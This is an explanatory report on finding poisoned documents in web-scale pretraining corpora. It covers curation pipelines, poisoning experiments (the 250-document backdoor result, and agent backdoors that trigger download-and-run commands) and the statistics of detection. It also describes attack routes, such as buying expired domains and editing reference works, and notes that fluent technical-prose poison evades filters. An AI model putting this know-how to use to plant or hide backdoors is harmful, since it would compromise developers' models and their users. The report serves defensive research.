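# Detecting poisoned documents in web-scale language model pretraining corpora

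## How pretraining corpora are built and what a poisoned document is

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next token in existing text. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The text used in this stage, called the pretraining corpus, now usually contains trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to get text into a future corpus.

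A poisoned document is one that somebody places in training data to make the model learn a behaviour its developer does not want. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only in response to a particular string or context, called the trigger. Developers would much rather find such documents before training, because removing the behaviour later may require retraining the model from scratch. Very few documents may be enough. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that 250 were enough, regardless of the size of the model or dataset.

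### From web page to training document

A curation pipeline is a sequence of filters that turns a web crawl into a pretraining corpus. Two open corpora, FineWeb and Dolma 3, have well-documented pipelines. FineWeb is a collection of English web text from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Dolma 3 for its Olmo 3 models. Commercial developers publish much less. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes curation strategies as closely guarded trade secrets, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a commercial pipeline checks for poison.

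Suppose a small cooking blog publishes a soup recipe. Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007, fetches the page and stores its raw HTML. The April 2024 snapshot held 2.7 billion pages and 386 tebibytes of HTML, according to Hugging Face. FineWeb's first filter then compares the page's address with a blocklist of malicious and adult sites. This is the closest the pipeline comes to a security check, but it examines only the address, so the blog passes regardless of what its text contains.

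Next, a program called Trafilatura extracts the main text from the HTML and discards menus and other boilerplate. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made plain text, but Penedo and colleagues found that this version kept too much menu text and that models trained on it performed worse. A poison detector has to work on the extracted text, because the model is not trained on the original page.

A small classifier then estimates the probability that the text is English, and FineWeb keeps documents that score at least 0.65. FineWeb next applies rules about surface features, such as the number of words, the amount of repetition and the share of lines that end in punctuation. To find new rules, Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl. They derived 16 candidate rules from the statistics whose distributions differed, then tested each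 rule by training small models on 28 billion tokens of the filtered text and comparing benchmark scores. They kept three rules in the final pipeline, which together removed about 22 percent of tokens and raised the average score by about 1 percent.

This selection method was very unlikely to produce a poison filter. A rule that removed 250 poisoned documents and nothing else would not have changed the benchmark scores, so the team would have had no reason to keep it.

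The recipe may also exist in many copies, on mirrors and aggregator sites, and the pipeline removes most of these with a technique called MinHash. The program breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the share of these runs that they have in common. Comparing every pair directly would take too long, so the program reduces each document to 112 short numbers, computed so that any one of them matches between two documents with probability *s*. It sorts the numbers into 14 groups of 8 and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group. The probability of that is

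1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 56 percent for a similarity of 0.7, 77 percent for 0.75 and 98.8 percent for 0.85. The step therefore thins out mass copies of one poisoned text, as it does for any other text. Two documents with only a short phrase in common fall far below this range.

FineWeb deduplicates each crawl separately because models trained on a jointly deduplicated version scored worse. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb many times. Ai2 removed duplicates across all its crawls and kept the most recent copy.

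The last step is the quality classifier, a small trained model that scores documents for usefulness. FineWeb doesn't use one, but its subset FineWeb-Edu does. To build it, the team had the language model Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the grades. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifier for Dolma 3, which was trained on chatbot conversations and answers to questions as examples of good text, and on a general web corpus as examples of bad text. Both classifiers measure how closely a document resembles a certain kind of writing, so a false statement in clear textbook prose can score very well.

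In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran public curation pipelines on the output of tools that opponents of AI use to feed junk or deliberately wrong text to crawlers. They concluded that curation keeps documents based on their format, without checking whether the content is correct.

The figures that Ettinger and colleagues give for Dolma 3's web text show how much each stage removes.

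| Stage | What the stage depends on | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | HTML structure | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language identification | Address, length, symbols, repetition, stock spam phrases, language | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicate removal | Identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Overlap between documents | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passage removal | Long strings that recur anywhere | 9.7 billion |
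| Quality scoring and mixing | Topic and resemblance to model answers | 3.15 billion |

About one in eighty of the initial web documents remains in the training mix. Most of those removed are duplicates, spam and text in other languages, so this ratio is not a poisoned document's chance of remaining. Quality scoring can even help the attacker. Ai2 repeats high-scoring web text in the training mix, so the model may train on a well-written poisoned page several times.

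None of these steps is designed to find poisoned documents. The closest equivalent in Dolma 3 is a privacy filter that covers only the academic PDFs. A language model, Gemma 3 12B, read the first page of each of roughly 156 million documents to look for sensitive personal information, and the resulting rules removed 4.9 percent of them. The published recipe for the web text has no such step.

### How large the corpora are

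FineWeb had grown from its original 15 trillion tokens to 18.5 trillion by July 2025, according to its dataset card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*. The card doesn't give the total number of documents, but the row counts in the data viewer for Hugging Face's *fineweb* add up to 24.3 billion through December 2024, excluding one crawl whose count is missing. If documents in the six crawls added since then are of similar length, FineWeb now has about 26 billion documents, averaging some 700 tokens each.

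Dolma 3 comes in two easily confused versions. The pool holds all the text that came through cleaning, while the mix is what Olmo 3 was trained on, after Ai2 dropped some text and repeated other text. The download page for Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* directs anyone interested in the training data to the mix. A search of the pool can turn up a poisoned document that Olmo 3 was never trained on.

| Corpus | Tokens | Documents |
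|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, July 2025 | 18.5 trillion | about 26 billion |
| Dolma 3 pool | 9.31 trillion | 9.97 billion |
| Dolma 3 training mix | 5.93 trillion | 3.87 billion |

### The parts of a poisoned document

A typical backdoor document contains some ordinary text, the trigger, and an example of the behaviour that the model should learn to produce after the trigger. The ordinary text does not help a detector. Anyone who knew the trigger could identify the document immediately, but the developer does not know it, and it may be a common phrase. Detection therefore has to rely on the behaviour, and how visible that is depends on what the attacker wants.

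Some attackers try to make a model useless on a subject by teaching it to produce gibberish when the trigger appears. Gibberish is easy to spot. Language switching, where the trigger makes the model change from, say, English to German, can be harder to spot because both halves of the document may be fluent, and many legitimate web pages also mix languages.

False beliefs and brand preferences are harder to see. Graf and colleagues tested poison that favoured one company over a rival, with pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. Documents of this kind need no special string, because any mention of the subject can bring out the bias, and a single one reads like somebody's opinion. (By the strict definition this is poisoning without a backdoor.)

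Attackers may also target models that work as agents, which run commands and use software on a person's behalf. In these models, the trigger would set off a harmful action, such as deleting files, and the poisoned text could look like ordinary code or technical documentation. Graf and colleagues include jailbreaks as another aim, where the poison makes a model comply with harmful requests.

Poisoned documents can enter a corpus in several ways. The simplest is for an attacker to publish new pages and wait for a crawler to collect them. Zhang and colleagues found output of the anti-AI tools in Common Crawl, and one page of it in FineWeb. An attacker can also add text to other people's pages through public comment sections, or edit a reference work such as Wikipedia, which many developers include on purpose. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up only 0.067 percent of the documents in the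 Dolma 3 pool, however. If a dataset consists of web addresses rather than stored text, an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what it serves.

### Perplexity

One obvious way to look for gibberish is to measure how surprising a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the perplexity is

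PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all *N* tokens. An equivalent recipe is to multiply the probabilities together, take the *N*th root and invert the result.

Suppose a model treats each word in "The kettle began to boil" as one token and gives the five words probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The product of these probabilities is 0.00001, and its fifth root is 0.1. The perplexity is the inverse of that root, 10, which roughly means that the uncertainty at each word is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely options. If the last word were "parliament" instead, with a probability of two in a million, the perplexity would rise to 100.

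The jump is large because the text is short. The same substitution in a document of 700 tokens, about the average length in FineWeb, would raise the perplexity by less than 2 percent. A brief oddity can therefore go unnoticed in a whole document's score even though it would stand out if each passage were scored separately.

Perplexity also varies widely among unpoisoned texts. Penedo and colleagues found that small models trained on FineWeb had average perplexities of 5.6 on code from GitHub, 14.5 on one sample of ordinary web text and 32.3 on scientific papers. Two sets of tweets averaged 99 and 247. The figures also depend on the model. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 23.4 on the same scientific papers. A high value means that the model assigned low probability to the text's tokens, whatever the reason.

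### Measuring a detector

Three numbers describe how well a detector works, and it is easiest to define them on a toy corpus. Let it hold 1,000 documents, of which 10 are poisoned. The prevalence, the share of documents that are poisoned, is then 1 percent. Suppose the detector gives these results:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
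| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that it wrongly flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here 8 out of 107, or about 7.5 percent. If poisoned documents become rarer but the kinds of clean and poisoned documents stay the same, precision falls while recall and the false positive rate don't change.

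Whether this is a good detector depends on what the developer wants to do with the flags. For example, the developer could delete all 107 flagged documents without looking at them, which would remove most of the poison along with a tenth of the clean text.

Developers already accept losses on this scale when they get something in return. The FineWeb team gave up 22 percent of its tokens for slightly better models, although it rejected another rule that would have removed around 30 percent. A poison filter doesn't improve benchmark scores, so developers would probably tolerate only a smaller loss, but the filter still would not need near-perfect precision. For removal, the number of poisoned documents that remain matters more than precision. If a behaviour takes about 250 documents to teach and an attacker has planted 1,000, a filter with 80 percent recall leaves 200, which is too few, while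 one with 70 percent recall leaves 300, which is enough.

The other task is identification, which means finding out which documents are poisoned. A developer needs this to trace the attacker, warn others who use the same corpus, or work out what an already trained model may have learned. A reviewer then has to check every flagged document, and in the toy corpus 99 of the 107 flagged documents are not poisoned. Each check can also be slow. A reviewer can recognise a page of gibberish in seconds, but for a fluent page with a false claim, they have to establish that the claim is false and then work out whether its author meant to mislead a model or was simply wrong.

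## Pretraining experiments on how few poisoned documents are enough

How much recall a filter needs depends on how many poisoned documents a model can be trained on without learning the attacker's intended behaviour. Researchers estimate that number by poisoning a corpus, pretraining a model on it and testing for the behaviour. Pretraining is expensive, so these experiments are few and use models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

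### Poison as a percentage of the corpus

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to follow poison from pretraining through to a finished chatbot, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent, or 100 million, were poisoned. They then put the models through post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a chatbot that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

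The team tried four attacks: denial of service, jailbreaking, belief manipulation and context extraction. In denial of service, a trigger should make the model produce gibberish. In context extraction, a trigger should make it repeat its prompt, which may contain private information. Belief manipulation uses no trigger and aims to make the model favor certain products or state falsehoods.

Every attack except the jailbreak still had a measurable effect after post-training. Models poisoned with the denial-of-service attack produced gibberish for up to 100 percent of triggered prompts, but without the trigger they answered as fluently as clean models. The jailbreak trigger did change the models' behaviour, but often made them produce incoherent text. The team suspected that the models were too weak to learn anything more complicated, so it is unclear whether better models would have learned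 the jailbreak.

For the denial-of-service attack, the team also reduced the share of poisoned data in tenfold steps. A share of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and the lowest share with a clear effect after post-training was 0.001 percent, or one million tokens.

Every model in the study saw the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the absolute amount of poison mattered. If the percentage matters, the result is fairly reassuring for developers of large models, because the same 0.001 percent of the Dolma 3 training mix would be about 59 million tokens, which is a lot of text to plant.

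### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied model size and the amount of training text separately. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. The eight resulting combinations used corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

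They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every configuration with three different random seeds, which makes 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models. The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured it by having each model continue 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the outputs. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

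With 100 documents the attack failed in every configuration. With 250 it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the 600-million-parameter model's standard corpus of 12 billion tokens. That share was about 22 times as large, but the attack was no stronger. The number of poisoned documents needed hardly grew with the size of the corpus.

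Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts showing when each model learned the backdoor. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the corpus contained 250 or 500 of them. The 600-million-parameter model needed somewhere between 150 and 250. With 250 poisoned documents, its final increase in perplexity was about 240, compared with 400 or more for the larger models.

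No run used between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the threshold for this behaviour could be anywhere in that range. A cautious developer would want a filter to leave no more than 100 poisoned documents in the corpus. If an attacker plants *N* documents, the filter needs a recall of at least 1 − 100/*N*, which is 60 percent for 250 documents, 90 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 10,000.

### What changes the number

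Full pretraining runs cost too much to vary every factor, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open family of models with published checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on.

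The one exception was the number of poisoned examples in each batch, the set of training text a model processes before adjusting its parameters. When a batch contained many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total. The team suspected that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text, so extra examples in the same batch add less. This should not matter much in practice, because a few hundred documents scattered at random through a web corpus would rarely share a batch.

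Clean text seen before the poison did not protect the model. The team took three checkpoints, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained each at the same learning rate on batches containing only poisoned documents. All three had learned the backdoor after four batches. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors, though ones that were equally strong at first faded at different speeds.

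The poisoned Pythia model also scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks. A developer who skipped data filtering and relied on ordinary capability tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

Training settings can change the number considerably. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach 80 percent success at language switching, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But when they raised the learning rate sixteenfold, the number fell from 90 to 20.

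The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, since 750 could fail even when they made up 49 percent of it. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and the effect of some other fine-tuning attacks depends on the percentage of poisoned data.

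The figure of 250 documents comes from testing one behaviour under one way of training. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching because they could measure them without post-training, and they warn that more complex behaviours may need more data. They did not test realistic post-training. In a simplified version, they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the new training directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may have no such examples.

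### A backdoor in a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and a much fuller post-training process. They pretrained Qwen3-design models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by writing command-line commands. This post-training began with imitation of good examples, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

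The planted behaviour was to output a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that could already exist on the user's machine.

The headline figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the harmful command, which gives much higher numbers than a single attempt does. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure suits a deployed agent because the agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table shows averages over three seeds at the end of post-training.

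| Model size | Ordinary string, at least 1 of 32 | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every attempt had the same probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³². For the rare string at 4 billion parameters, *p* was 1.8 percent, which would give 44 percent. The actual figure was 10.5 percent, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts, and the backdoor almost always failed on the rest.

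Post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the ordinary string in the largest model, the success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage and 92.7 percent after the last. Before post-training, the rate averaged 30.2 percent across three runs, and was 1.3 percent in one of them, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Testing only the pretrained model could therefore have missed a backdoor that later worked well.

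The poison behind these figures reads as ordinary technical prose. A version that imitated chat transcripts, which a simple format check might find, reached only 3.2 percent with the ordinary string in the largest model. This is bad for detection because the more visible poison was also weaker.

A share of 0.1 percent is far more poison than Souly and colleagues used. It amounts to roughly 500,000 documents, because they averaged only about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model. In a single run at 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4 percent of prompts with the trigger (about 14 out of 1,000) and on none without it. A run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8 percent, which suggests that differences this small are mostly noise.

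### Does the count or the rate matter?

Hu and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which the corpus grew with the model, as in the main experiment by Souly and colleagues. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, success should stay about the same as the corpus grows, or rise if larger models learn the behaviour more readily. If only their share of the corpus mattered, success should fall. These are the results for the rare string, with one run per cell.

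| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | no run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | no run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The row for 50,000 documents fits neither pattern. Results can vary widely with the seed alone (the three runs of the 4-billion model at 0.1 percent ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent), so the table can't settle the dispute, but it suggests that 250 documents are too few for this behaviour. The ordinary string also scored zero with 250 documents at all three sizes.

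This contradicts the earlier result less directly than it might seem, because these documents are short. A set of 250 totals about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of what Souly and colleagues planted. The row for 2,500 documents is the closest match in tokens. Nobody has tested systematically whether the number of documents or their total length matters more.

Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model and the corpus together, which is the main weakness in the case for a constant count. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, and this might have offset the extra clean text. They varied the corpus size while holding the model size fixed only for the two smaller models. The count stayed constant in those runs, but the largest corpus was only four times the size of the smallest.

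In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that a fixed number of inserted documents has less effect in a larger corpus. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, with up to 256 copies of each, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The inserted text was the same in both corpora, so it made up 0.08 percent of the smaller one and 0.016 percent of the larger. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised it less well. The models also forgot text that appeared only early in training, much as the Pythia backdoors faded under clean training.

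Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found an even stronger dependence on rate. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu and trained a model with 70 million parameters. It learned almost nothing about these people until the biographies made up around 30 percent of the tokens. At 20 percent, it had still learned almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain that a model with limited capacity learns whatever reduces its prediction error most, which leaves out facts below a certain frequency. That threshold falls as models get larger.

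Both findings are compatible with the near-constant count. A backdoor is one simple rule, while the biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts. At a 20 percent share, a single biography made up only about 0.00006 percent of the tokens, less than half the share that 250 poisoned documents had in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus. That model also had almost 200 times as many parameters as the one trained on the biographies. Memorising a passage word for word is also different from learning a backdoor, which has the advantage that little or nothing in the clean text contradicts the trigger. Still, Wei and colleagues varied corpus size over a wider range at fixed model size than Souly and colleagues did, and they found dilution, so it would be risky to assume that backdoors are immune to it.

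Two theoretical papers from September 2026 address parts of the question. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a very small classifier that they can solve exactly. They ask how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it shifts an input, when the share of poison is π. In a model whose internal features stay fixed during training, the required strength α follows

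α ∝ π^(−1/2)

while in a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, it follows

α ∝ π^(−1/4).

If the share of poison falls by a factor of 100, the first kind of model needs a trigger ten times as strong, but the second needs one only about three times as strong. This would explain why diluting poison helps less than older theory suggested, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, because the required strength still rises. The second formula implies that the largest standard run by Souly and colleagues needed a trigger about twice as strong as the smallest did, yet both used the same trigger and the attack did not weaken. The experiments accompanying the theory also use only simple image data, and it is unclear what trigger strength would mean for a phrase in a document.

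In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measure how poison damages a model's general quality, using the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text as the poison rate ε grows. In small language models, Δ roughly follows a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*. If training were a smooth problem, the exponent *a* would normally be 2, because the error is flat at its minimum and rises only with ε² when poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The exponents for their trained models were not whole numbers.

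To explain this, they solve a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme data points carry much of the information, and *q* describes how rare the extremes are. If parameters and training samples grow in proportion, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2). If the samples first become plentiful relative to the parameters, the exponent is 2 − 2/*q*. For *q* = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second.

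Halder and colleagues state that they did not measure how well backdoors worked, so their exponents don't show whether backdoor success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage. A model may need very few examples to learn a rule such as a backdoor, even if general damage depends on the percentage. Their result is still a reason for caution about extrapolation, because it shows that the effect of poison can follow different laws at different ratios of data to parameters.

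### Beyond the tested scale

That ratio is one of the largest differences between the experiments and commercial practice. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. The corpora also differ in absolute size, with the Dolma 3 training mix about 23 times as large as the biggest corpus in the 250-document experiments. There appears to be no published replication with a model above 13 billion parameters.

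No experiment has shown that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a model trained on trillions of tokens, or that a harmful behaviour planted with so few would survive full post-training. The run with 2,500 documents comes closest to showing such survival, but the effect was very weak and the model was small. It is also unclear how model size changes the effect of post-training. Attack success rose with model size in the agent experiments, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But in the comment-injection runs by Graf and colleagues, larger models kept proportionally less of the planted bias after instruction tuning. Many developers also train on selected high-quality text after main pretraining, and nobody knows how that stage affects whether poison survives.

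Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggested that developers test this on their own models by deliberately including harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and checking which ones remain at the end.

The dispute between count and rate makes less difference for detection than one might expect, because poisoned documents would be rare either way. If an attacker needs a fixed rate, and that rate is the 0.00016 percent from the 13-billion-parameter model, poisoning the Dolma 3 training mix would take about 5,700 documents of 1,680 tokens each, or one document in 680,000. If 250 documents are enough, the proportion is one in 15 million.

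## Statistical arguments about finding a few hundred documents among billions

Suppose a corpus contains 10 billion documents, about as many as the Dolma 3 pool, and 250 of them are poisoned, which was enough to poison the models in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The prevalence is then one poisoned document in 40 million.

### Precision when poison is very rare

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged document is poisoned. Let π be the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Poisoned documents that the detector flags make up a share π*r* of the corpus, and clean documents that it flags make up (1 − π)*f*. The precision is therefore

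π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

A detector with 99 percent recall (*r*) and a 0.1 percent false positive rate (*f*) would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 10 million clean ones, a precision of about 0.0025 percent. A flag is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a document is poisoned by *r*/*f* = 990, but that only raises them from one in 40 million to about one in 40,000. For a flagged document to be as likely poisoned as clean, *f* would have to fall to about 2.5 in 100 million, or about 250 false flags in the whole corpus.

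The table also shows a corpus with one poisoned document per million, or 10,000 in total. Recall is 99 percent throughout.

| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision, 250 poisoned | Precision, 10,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10 million | 0.0025% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.25% | 9.0% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 2.4% | 49.7% |
| 2.5 in 100 million | 250 | 49.7% | 97.5% |

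Detectors of AI-written text give some idea of the false positive rates to expect on real web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on Common Crawl pages from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, so nearly every flag was false. One open detector, set to a false positive rate of 1 percent on benchmark texts, had a rate of 4.5 percent on English pages and 28.5 percent on bilingual pages. A commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages, but even that rate, about one in 10,000, would produce about a million false flags in 10 billion documents.

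It is also hard to prove that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* clean documents, the 95 percent upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*. A developer would therefore need to test 120 million clean documents without a false alarm to show, at that confidence level, that the rate is at most 2.5 in 100 million. Published tests rarely come near this. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate reported for clean ones.

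Combining detectors could greatly reduce false positives. If three detectors each have a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and make their mistakes independently, all three will flag only about ten clean documents in the whole corpus. Independence is a plausible assumption. Visokay and colleagues compared a trained classifier with a perplexity-based method on 1.77 million older English pages. Both methods flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if they were independent. However, requiring agreement lowers recall. If three detectors each catch 60 percent of the poison and their misses are also independent, all three will flag only about 22 percent of it.

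### How much a filter adds to the attacker's work

Low precision matters much less to a developer who deletes every flagged document. The detector with 99 percent recall would remove 0.1 percent of the clean text and leave two or three of the 250 poisoned documents.

The attacker can respond by planting more. Out of *N* planted documents, (1 − *r*)*N* remain after filtering, so leaving 250 in the corpus takes

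*N* = 250 / (1 − *r*).

A filter with recall *r* multiplies the number of poisoned documents an attacker must plant by 1/(1 − *r*), regardless of the size of the corpus or the prevalence of poisoned documents. If 250 documents must get past the filter, the attacker has to plant 2,500 at 90 percent recall and 25,000 at 99 percent. How much this deters an attacker depends on how the documents enter the corpus. Someone who controls a large website can easily add 2,500 pages, but it would be hard to make 2,500 edits to a reference work without anyone noticing.

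The formula assumes that the attacker's documents have the same recall as the test documents, which may be the weakest point of the argument. Suppose a filter has 90 percent recall because it catches nine kinds of poison and always misses a tenth kind. The multiplier is 1 for an attacker who uses the tenth kind, and 250 documents are still enough. Average recall is therefore a poor measure of protection unless it also holds for the kinds of poison that are hardest to catch.

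### Counting flags and reading samples

Instead of looking for individual documents, a developer might check whether the detector flags more of them than expected. Suppose the clean text should produce *B* flags. If the false flags are independent, their number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √*B*. An extra 250 flags exceed three standard deviations only if

*B* < (250/3)² ≈ 6,900,

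which requires a false positive rate below about 0.7 per million. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the standard deviation is about 3,200, so the 248 extra flags disappear in the noise. With 10,000 poisoned documents there would be 9,900 extra flags, or 3.1 standard deviations, which is just enough in principle. The developer would have to predict the number of false flags to better than 0.1 percent, though.

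Real counts vary more than this. Visokay and colleagues found that false flags cluster by website, apparently because page templates set off the detector. If false flags come in batches of 100 pages, the standard deviation is ten times larger and the limit on *B* falls from 6,900 to 69. The open detector's false positive rate on English-language pages also ranged from 9.0 to 12.9 percent, depending on how heavily other sites linked to the page's site. Shifting 1 percent of a 10-billion-page corpus from the group with the lowest rate to the group with the highest would add 3.9 million flags. An unusual flag count therefore probably has a cause other than poisoning, and a normal count is no evidence that the corpus is clean.

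Reading documents at random doesn't work either. The probability that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent only when *n* is about 120 million. At ten seconds per document, reading that many would take one person more than 160 years of full-time work, even if they recognised every poisoned document immediately.

Reading a random sample of the flagged documents is much more promising. The 10 million flagged documents include 248 poisoned ones, a precision of about 0.0025 percent, so reading about 120,000 of them would take some 330 hours and give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A single poisoned document could be enough to recover many of the others if it reveals a trigger that the developer can look up in a string index, so the detector could still be useful for this purpose despite its low precision.

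### How far poisoned documents must stand out

Most detectors score each document and flag those whose scores pass a threshold. Using all the scores might reveal more than counting flags at one threshold. In statistics, finding a few shifted values among many ordinary ones is called sparse-mixture detection. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) presents the limits of such detection in a simple model, building on results by Yuri Ingster.

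In this model, the scores of clean documents follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Poisoned documents have the same distribution, but with a higher mean μ. Let *n* be the number of documents, and write the prevalence as *n*^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2*t* ln *n*). For very large *n*, a test can reliably tell whether any shifted documents are present if *t* is greater than

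- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

Below this boundary, every test becomes no better than guessing.

With 250 poisoned documents in 10 billion, β = ln(40,000,000) / ln(10,000,000,000) = 0.760. The second formula gives *t* = 0.260, and so μ = 3.46. Poisoned documents must score on average about 3.5 standard deviations higher than clean ones for their presence to be detectable.

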